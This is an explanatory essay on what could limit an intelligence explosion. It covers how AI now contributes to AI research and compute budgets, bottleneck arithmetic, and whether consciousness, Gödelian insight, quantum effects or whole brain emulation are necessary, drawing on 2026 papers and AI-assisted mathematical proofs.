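# Which capabilities limit an intelligence explosion

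## What an intelligence explosion is and what it means to limit one

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, accelerating AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Nobody has yet observed one. It might require consciousness, computer copies of human brains, an intelligence as broad as a person's, or only skill at AI research. Other candidate requirements are resources rather than abilities, such as chips, electricity and data.

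The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. The better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He made a good guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, records that Good expected the machine by 2000, which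 was too early.

Good's argument depends on one capacity, designing machines, which he treated as a single mental activity. In 2026, this design work is done by thousands of people using a great many chips. What could limit an intelligence explosion depends on what that work consists of.

### How people and AI systems improve AI today

Companies make a model such as Claude or GPT by training it, a process in which a program adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model predicts data or solves tasks well. Most of the labour goes into finding out what to train and how. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try, such as a technique that might raise performance or a possible cause of odd behaviour. Second, they design experiments, which includes writing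 and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments, spreading large ones over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Fourth, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. When enough ideas have worked in experiments, the company commits to a final training run, which can last three months or more, and evaluates the resulting model.

AI systems now contribute to every stage of AI research, though unevenly. In one early experiment, they predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and in some cases they beat human experts. They also generate training data, draw charts and find patterns across experiments. There is less evidence about how well they can monitor a large training run. Their biggest contribution is code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that Claude was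 writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite another Anthropic measurement, the proportion of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose quickly, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but about three-quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement.

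All of this runs on computing power, or compute, which has three uses. Training compute goes into the final model, experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including the ones that work as researchers. The final training run takes a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

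Inference was long a small part of research compute, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but they found no public data on how much the leading companies spend on inference for research. The split between inference and experiments matters because a company with a fixed stock of chips has fewer left for experiments when it uses more to run AI researchers.

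### The loop and its speed

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Writers disagree about how much of the work the AI must do for the term to apply. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also includes cases in which people still do nearly everything and cases in which the gains soon taper off. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by Ord's definition, which usefully leaves open whether an explosion will follow. Other technologies have similar loops. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips.

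The loop can pass through software or hardware, and the delays differ greatly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that manufacture more chips. Training a new model takes about three months. Putting a new chip design into production and making a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues focus on this form, partly because a company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately.

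A loop can also speed progress up without making it accelerate for long. Suppose that AI tools make every researcher three times as productive and then stop improving. Progress jumps to a faster pace and stays there, or slows again as good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues study a more demanding condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing hardware. If the quality of AI software doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in under seven, progress is accelerating. If every doubling takes twelve months, growth is only exponential. If the doublings take twelve, fifteen and nineteen months, progress is slowing.

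"Explosion" currently has two technical meanings, both from September 2026 papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues use it to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows how growth could become infinite in a finite time. In it, computer speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience time, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so an infinite number of doublings would happen within four years. Physical limits would prevent this, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He interprets the infinity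 in the equations as marking a date before which they must stop describing the world.

Ord also shows that growth can fit one meaning without fitting the other. If a capability A grows at a rate proportional to A², it reaches infinity on a definite date. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A), growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but A remains finite on every date. Reaching infinity also requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero, which is impossible while each cycle includes a three-month training run. Growth of the A × log(A) kind could deliver decades of progress in a year and still fall outside Cunningham and colleagues' definition. Since any real process will level off somewhere, years of progress compressed into months is the more useful standard for asking what limits it. That standard is imprecise, and Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that it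 is tricky to define.

They also treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense, but it is not enough by itself. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one is 1% shorter than the last, progress accelerates without outside help, but the eleventh doubling still takes almost eleven months. Progress could also accelerate sharply and then reach a ceiling before advancing far.

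### Four claims about a capability

When people say that an intelligence explosion "depends on" some capability, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A capability is necessary if no explosion can happen without it, and sufficient if an explosion follows once it exists. Good's argument, if it works, shows that ultraintelligence is sufficient. It gives no reason to think ultraintelligence is necessary, since a machine might surpass everyone at designing machines but still write novels poorly. Its sufficiency is also open to dispute. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI can take over all AI research and an explosion need not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find too quickly, or because the loop may have to wait for an input that AI cannot supply. Chalmers is more sympathetic to Good, but still makes an exception for what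 he calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of inclination, or someone actively preventing it.

Some capabilities accompany an intelligence explosion without limiting it. AI systems learned to explain why a joke is funny during roughly the same years in which they learned to write software, but AI research would go on much as before if they couldn't explain jokes. It is easy to mistake a capability like this for a limiting one, because larger and better-trained models have improved at so many things at once that almost any ability correlates with progress.

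The binding constraint is the ability or input whose improvement would speed the process most at a given moment, while improving the others would add little. It changes with circumstances, even when what is necessary stays the same. Electricity is necessary for every training run, but a company with more power than its chips can use gains nothing from another power station. Electricity could also be the binding constraint. Anthropic allows that AI progress could be limited by chip fabrication or the electricity grid rather than by the models' intelligence.

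A constraint can also slow progress without being necessary. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a new bottleneck, but recursive self-improvement doesn't require a person to read every change. Anthropic could rely more on the automated reviewer that already checks proposed changes for bugs, or accept more mistakes, so human review limits the pace for as long as the company wants people to do it.

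### How the constraint moves

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If an AI system makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days. That makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster (100/55). The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

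The table splits the example's other 50 days into 20 days of choosing experiments and judging results and 30 days of waiting for experiments to run. This split is only illustrative.

| What has improved | Coding (days) | Choosing and judging (days) | Waiting for experiments (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Coding, 10 times faster | 5 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 1.8 |
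| Coding, 100 times faster | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Coding and judging, 10 times faster | 5 | 2 | 30 | 37 | 2.7 |
| Everything, 10 times faster | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10.0 |

Coding is necessary in every row, but the benefit of improving it changes. At the start, improving coding saves the most time. After the first tenfold gain, improving it further is nearly the least useful option. Another tenfold gain in coding saves four and a half days, while the same gain in judgement saves eighteen. Once judgement has improved as well, waiting takes up 30 of the remaining 37 days and becomes the binding constraint, rather than any ability.

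The example simplifies real research in a few ways. It assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same proportions, when in practice people do more of whatever has become easier. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this kind of work would not have happened without Claude. When output grows this way, the increase overstates how much faster the important work is going.

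The shares can also change. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing range of research tasks, so each advance in software would speed up a larger part of the work. If AI could speed up work that fills 90 of the 100 days, the same tenfold gain would cut the project to 19 days, a 5.3-fold speed-up. How much the slow tasks hold back the fast ones also depends on how strongly the two depend on each other. Economists call inputs that depend on each other complements.

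Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the AI systems themselves. Suppose a model depends on two processes whose compute requirements add together, and AI is good at reducing only one of them. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, but once the other process uses nearly all the compute, progress stalls until AI learns to improve that one too. Progress can also stall because a component has little room to improve. Code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably help more with the parts of model-building where checking whether a change worked takes few resources. During a spurt, progress could look just like the beginning of an explosion, and observers could tell the difference only by looking at the component that AI was not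 improving.

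## Whether the process needs consciousness

Some philosophers think that no machine can match human thought without being conscious. If they are right, either AI research will always need people for its hardest steps, or engineers will have to learn to build conscious machines first. The claim concerns phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples.

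Several other abilities are called consciousness but are defined only by what a system does. A system monitors itself if it tracks its own errors. It has attention if it prioritizes some information over the rest, as language models do by calculating how much weight to give each earlier word. It has a model of itself if it can predict what it will do or fail at. These abilities could well help AI research. Conscious Entities (2017), a blog about the mind, discusses a proposal to have robots report their inner states so that people can find out why the robots acted as they did. Such reports could be useful whether or not the robots felt anything.

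Everyday words like "surprised" blur the difference between what a system does and what it feels. Describing an earlier result from an attempt on a famous mathematical problem, Anthropic wrote that "Even Claude was surprised by its own finding". People can check from Claude's work whether it expected something else and treated the result with suspicion, but whether it felt surprise is a separate question.

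### Performance without mention of experience

The case against needing consciousness is that the process continues as long as AI systems get better at designing AI systems. A company can measure that improvement, for example as higher test scores from the same compute, without knowing whether the system doing the designing is conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions", and argues that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious.

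The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His definition "leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious and has subjective experiences". The writer Magnus Vinding quotes it in *Consciousness: Orthogonal or Crucial?* in order to dispute it.

However, a definition can't settle a causal question. The instruction "boil an egg" doesn't mention heat, but boiling an egg requires it. Perhaps only conscious systems can produce the outputs that the loop requires. Anyone who argues this has to name something that AI design needs and that only conscious experience makes possible.

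Most reasons for doubting that computers can be conscious do not concern what computers can do. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen of these reasons by what digital systems supposedly lack. Three concern which outputs a system can produce from which inputs, four concern the algorithm it uses to produce them, and seven concern its physical make-up, such as living cells or electromagnetic fields. The last eleven could all be correct about a system that designs excellent AI, so they would not stop AI from designing better AI. Campero and colleagues warn, however, that some objections fit more than one group, depending on how one reads them.

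### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that the human mind is not a computer. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later revived the argument. Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that, for any given set of axioms, some true mathematical statements do not follow from them.

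A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. For any such system F with enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved it, F would have proved something false. So if F proves only true statements, it cannot prove this sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

Lucas then argues that a person can see that the sentence is true. A computer running F cannot prove it, so he concludes that the person is not that computer, and the same reasoning applies to every other computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if he is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

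Penrose's version is a proof by contradiction. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Assume that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
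3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ should contain everything she can work out on this assumption, so the assumption is false.

The second step is the weak one, because nobody knows that human mathematical reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms he accepted, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. Without a guarantee of soundness, the mathematician can establish only that if F′ is consistent, the Gödel sentence is true. F′ can prove this too, so she has no advantage over it.

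In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) also concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is non-mechanical, a view he traces to Gödel himself. He adds theorems implying that Lucas's reasoning leads to an inconsistent arithmetic. According to *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a recent work on Gödelian limits in AI, human mathematical reasoning faces the same incompleteness as an AI system's if a finite formal system is a fair model of human reasoning.

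*Provability of Consistency* (2026) offers a different objection to the argument. It holds that Gödel's formula for consistency is stronger than consistency requires, and that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to the one the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind. That would remove the limitation on which Lucas relies, but the objection to step 2 doesn't depend on this result.

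Even a sound version of the Gödel argument wouldn't show that computers can't design better AI. A researcher who changes a training method needs the new model to perform better, and recognising an unprovable truth doesn't help with that. The argument's premises are also about what computers can work out and don't mention conscious experience. Penrose connects the two by further claiming that conscious understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

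### Quantum effects in the brain

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff think these processes are quantum effects. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's reasoning a "thoroughly dead horse" but treats the quantum proposal as a completely separate issue, so the proposal needs its own reply.

A modest version holds that the brain computes with delicate quantum states, as a quantum computer does, and that human-level intelligence might therefore be out of reach in practice for ordinary computers, which can simulate some quantum systems only with a dramatic slowdown. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, replies that there was no evidence of the brain working this way, and that nobody had observed the necessary quantum coherence in any similarly large and wet system. Even if the brain did rely on it, another method might solve the same problems. If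 quantum computing proved necessary, engineers could build quantum computers, which in Loosemore's view would delay an explosion only a little.

Penrose and Hameroff's own version involves quantum gravity and goes beyond what ordinary quantum computers could do. Loosemore dismisses it as speculation with no basis in current science. Chalmers has a better reply, because it works even if Penrose is right about the brain. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. An intelligence explosion would then still be possible, but a software-driven one would have to wait for a new kind of hardware, and perhaps for new physics.

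Chalmers considers perhaps the most important remaining objection to be that the brain might not be a mechanical system. On this view, some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are nonphysical but still affect what the brain does. If engineers could neither emulate nor create them, human-level AI might be impossible. Of all these objections, this one gives experience the most direct role in producing intelligent behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he sees little evidence for a form this strong, though in 2010 he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

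### Understanding and motives

The philosopher John Searle accepts that a computer could perform as if it understood, but denies that there would be a mind behind the performance. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers read like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argues that programs work only on the form of symbols, as this person does, that understanding requires grasping what the symbols mean, and that working on form alone can never produce that grasp. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

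Chalmers disagrees with the last premise because he thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same understanding. The loop can proceed whichever of them is right. The Chinese answers are correct even if nobody in the room understands them, and a better training algorithm would be just as useful if it were produced without understanding.

A system can work persistently towards a goal without wanting anything, and people can supply the goal. Searle also denied that computers have desires or motives of their own, and Chalmers thinks a lack of inclination is one of the defeaters that could prevent an explosion, since a capable system might do nothing with its abilities. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that AI can now solve some difficult mathematical problems from a single prompt that names the problem and adds instructions such as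 "Don't give up" and "Keep trying". Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, had tried some of these problems without success. AI companies can give the same instructions to systems that do AI research.

### Unified experience and wisdom

David Pearce and Magnus Vinding argue that an unconscious system would perform worse, at least at some things. In an extract from *The Biointelligence Explosion* on the website Qualia Computing, Pearce describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with six abilities. It binds scattered processing into one experience of the world, has a unified self, takes other minds' perspectives, distinguishes the important from the trivial, explores different states of consciousness, and has the rule-following skill with mathematics and language that IQ tests measure.

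Pearce argues for the first two from the premise that an intelligent agent needs an almost real-time simulation of its surroundings. In people, a unified experience provides this simulation, and they lose abilities when the unity breaks down. People with motion blindness, for example, cannot see movement. In his view, a personal computer has no such unity and is only a collection of separate algorithms, with no subject that could be intelligent.

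The disorders show that an agent needs to combine its information, but not that it has to feel the result. A driverless car merges the signals from its cameras and other sensors into a single model of the road and uses that model to steer, and few people think the car needs experiences to do so.

Pearce also concedes much of what the loop requires. He says that faster digital computers clearly strengthen the sixth ability, which he calls indispensable to higher mathematics and computer science. He does not think it is sufficient for advanced technology or, apparently, for programming AI. Of the other five abilities, AI research most obviously needs the ability to tell the important from the trivial. Pearce illustrates this ability by contrasting people who can name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. It does not seem to depend on unified experience,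 since one can judge a theorem's importance by what follows from it.

Vinding's argument concerns superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, a system that surpasses the best humans in practically every field, including general wisdom and scientific creativity. Wisdom includes ethics, and Vinding argues that nobody can make informed judgements about the importance of suffering without knowing what suffering is like. Scientific creativity has to extend to the science of the mind, which depends on accurate reports of experience, and an unconscious system has no experience to report. Vinding concludes that an unconscious system could not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

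An unconscious system might still write excellent ethics by learning from what people have written about suffering. Vinding would say that it didn't know what it was writing about, and he is plainly right about first-hand reports, because an unconscious system cannot accurately describe experiences it doesn't have. If Bostrom's "practically every field" includes such reports, his definition does not leave entirely open whether the system is conscious.

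But Vinding's examples come from ethics, the philosophy of mind and psychology. A system could understand none of these subjects and still find a cheaper way to train a model. If AI developers need to know how something feels, they can ask people. Vinding does doubt that an explosion is likely, but for other reasons. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he expects hardware production and energy to become bottlenecks even if a million times as many agents were writing software.

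### The proofs of 2026

For decades, sceptics could point out that computers had not done the kind of thinking Penrose had in mind. The mathematics magazine Plus remarked that the slow progress of AI gave his opinions some support. By September 2026, AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because its formal standard of success does not depend on conscious experience. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B".

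The most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs accepted the whole proof. Mathematical proofs based on set theory show that two of these programs cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it makes no unusual assumptions.

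The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, as Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, so a conscious person was part of the process. In the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also suggested the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, a step that Alpöge singles out and expects to astonish mathematicians. The proof therefore shows what Claude could contribute to a joint effort. The problems that Goldberg describes, where a person wrote one prompt, are less famous but better evidence of what AI can do without a conscious partner.

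These results suggest that consciousness has not been a separate obstacle to AI doing frontier mathematics, whether or not AI systems are conscious. If they lack experience, machines can do this work without it. If they have it, it came as a by-product of training them to predict data and solve tasks. Consciousness could still be necessary in that case, but it would not be the binding constraint, because developers would get it without separate work.

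The quantum objection is weaker, because the hardware is not in dispute. Claude runs on ordinary digital chips, which do not compute with coherent quantum states, so its part of the proof did not need such states, whatever they may do in the brain.

A defender of Searle could answer that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains no understanding. The proof is hard to read, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary language would fill about 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, which a mechanical check of formal steps doesn't require. This is a serious objection in mathematics, where understanding is a large part of the goal. It matters less for an intelligence explosion, because an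 AI company can use a better model before anyone understands why it is better.

None of this settles whether Claude is conscious, because a conscious system and an unconscious one could write the same 17 million lines. The answer depends partly on whether consciousness comes from the way a system organises its computation or from something else, such as its biology, and the proofs give no evidence about that. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about the objections they classify, and recommend assigning probabilities instead of expecting a final answer. The answer matters for how people ought to treat AI systems, even if it makes no difference to how fast those systems improve.

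Penrose's theory of consciousness could still be true, in which case Claude has no experience and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without it. A narrow form of his Gödelian argument also survives. Penrose claims that people can recognise truths that a given formal system cannot prove. Lean's axioms do prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a program that tried every possible proof would eventually have found one. No computer-checked proof could show that machines also recognise the truths Penrose means. But these truths would limit an intelligence explosion only if building better AI depended on at least one of them, and nothing in Gödel's theorem suggests that it does.

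## Whether the process needs mind uploading

One way to get an artificial AI researcher would be to copy a human researcher's brain into a computer, which is called whole brain emulation or mind uploading. The copy would have every ability the original person had, including any that nobody knows how to program. Some writers therefore expected emulation to be the first form of human-level AI, in which case an intelligence explosion might have begun with it.

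Much of the field still uses the definitions of simulation and emulation from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that make the system do it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

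### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The usual plan is to preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. To turn the diagram into a working model, researchers have to estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to its inputs. A computer then updates the model many times per simulated second, while a simulated body and surroundings supply its sensory input and respond to its motor signals.

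Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how it produces intelligence. Researchers need data about the brain's parts, and rules for how those parts change from moment to moment, and the intelligence should emerge when the model runs. They also need to know which details matter. Emulation is feasible only if, below some level of detail, a simple summary can replace the finer workings without changing what the brain does.

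Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The table gives the estimated demands of running a human brain in real time at some of these levels. The last column shows when $1 million would buy enough processing power, first if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and then if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

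| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Level 5 plus chemical concentrations | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
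| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Each step from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the processing required by a thousand or more, so the forecast depends heavily on which level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. They expected the most likely obstacles to be a lack of computing power and a lack of money for scanning.

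### Why emulation might have come first

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that AI research had no clear measure of how far away success was, whereas brain emulation had a well-defined goal that existing technology seemed able to reach with further improvement. Emulation would also avoid the search for the right algorithms, which Chalmers in 2010 considered the biggest obstacle to human-level AI. He thought nobody had come close to finding them.

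Chalmers uses emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible. He considers the brain a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws, and he expects people to be able to emulate it within centuries. An emulation would behave approximately as a person does, and he measures intelligence by behavior, so the emulation would count as human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will exist unless one of his defeaters, such as a disaster, prevents it.

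The emulation argument supports only human-level AI, and going further requires some other kind of improvement. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems, and he doubts that brain emulation is extendible. Making an emulation more accurate makes it more like the original brain, but beyond a certain point that doesn't make it more intelligent.

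### Speed, copying and editing

Emulated researchers could find that improvement themselves, because software has advantages over brains. On fast enough hardware, they could do a year's thinking in a month. A company with one excellent emulated researcher could run a thousand copies, without waiting decades to raise and train a thousand people. It could also edit a copy, test whether the change led to better research, and go back to the original if it didn't. Chalmers suggests that faster hardware, large clusters of emulations and modified emulations could all speed up the development of AI beyond human level.

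Copying uploaded minds could by itself transform an economy. The economist Robin Hanson explored the consequences in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers would keep copying their best workers for as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware. The emulations would also help build more computers to run more emulations. Hanson guessed that such an economy might double every month or so. The growth would come largely from more workers and more machines, so the emulations would not have to be cleverer than the people who were scanned. A software-driven intelligence explosion would require them to find better algorithms too.

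Today's AI models already have all three advantages of uploaded minds. They write much faster than people, and a company can run many copies of one trained model at once. They are also easier to improve by editing. Developers can use training to edit a model for better performance, but nobody knows which changes to a brain would produce a better researcher.

AI models are also far cheaper to run than brain emulations, according to rough estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong. One emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and would cost about $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. With current connections between chips, the emulation could run at most about five times faster than a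 person, because all the chips have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. All the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations, which would leave no chips for the emulations' experiments.

These numbers are based on a detailed model of each neuron. A neural network trained to imitate an emulation might need far less computing power, but the analysis gives no firm estimate of the savings. According to the analysis, it is also doubtful that such a network would keep matching the emulation's behavior over months or years.

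### Sufficient or necessary

Mind uploading could be sufficient for an intelligence explosion if the emulations were good researchers, could learn, and a company could afford enough of them. Most brain models so far reproduce how neurons respond to signals but leave out how synapses change with experience. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't remember an experiment it ran the day before.

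The much stronger claim that uploading is necessary requires every other route to a capable AI researcher to fail, and Chalmers's paper gives reasons to doubt that they all will. Evolution produced human intelligence without a brain to copy, and Chalmers thought that machine learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce human-level AI. Machine learning has since produced systems that help build their successors without any uploading, though it could still stall before it leads to an explosion.

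### From worms to flies

Brain emulation has advanced a great deal since 2008, but only in small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Four decades later, the best computer models of the worm reproduce basic sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl, but they do not learn.

This is difficult partly because wiring doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. Even a perfect wiring diagram of a person's brain would presumably leave out similar information.

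The largest complete wiring diagram, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took a decade of collaboration, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many. The largest detailed reconstructions of mouse and human brain tissue in the 2025 report were each about a cubic millimetre. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample.

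Researchers have already built a working model from an earlier map of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The model treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, yet it correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring can explain some behaviour, because the model was not trained to feed or groom.

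In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model supplies only a few commands, such as turning and moving forward. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into steps. Vision has little effect on what the fly does, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

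A team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton then attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. A worm has no legs, so the ability must have come from the training. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, unless the same training fails with the wrong wiring. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

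A 2024 hardware test simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real-time speed. It could not reproduce any particular person's brain because no human wiring diagram exists.

### What holds emulation back

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power to be a main obstacle, but the scarcest input now is data. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron. Datasets that combine neural wiring and activity from the same individual are very rare. Hardware is still an obstacle to emulating mammal brains, but the difficulty is now memory and communication between chips more than raw calculation. The field is also small, with fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation.

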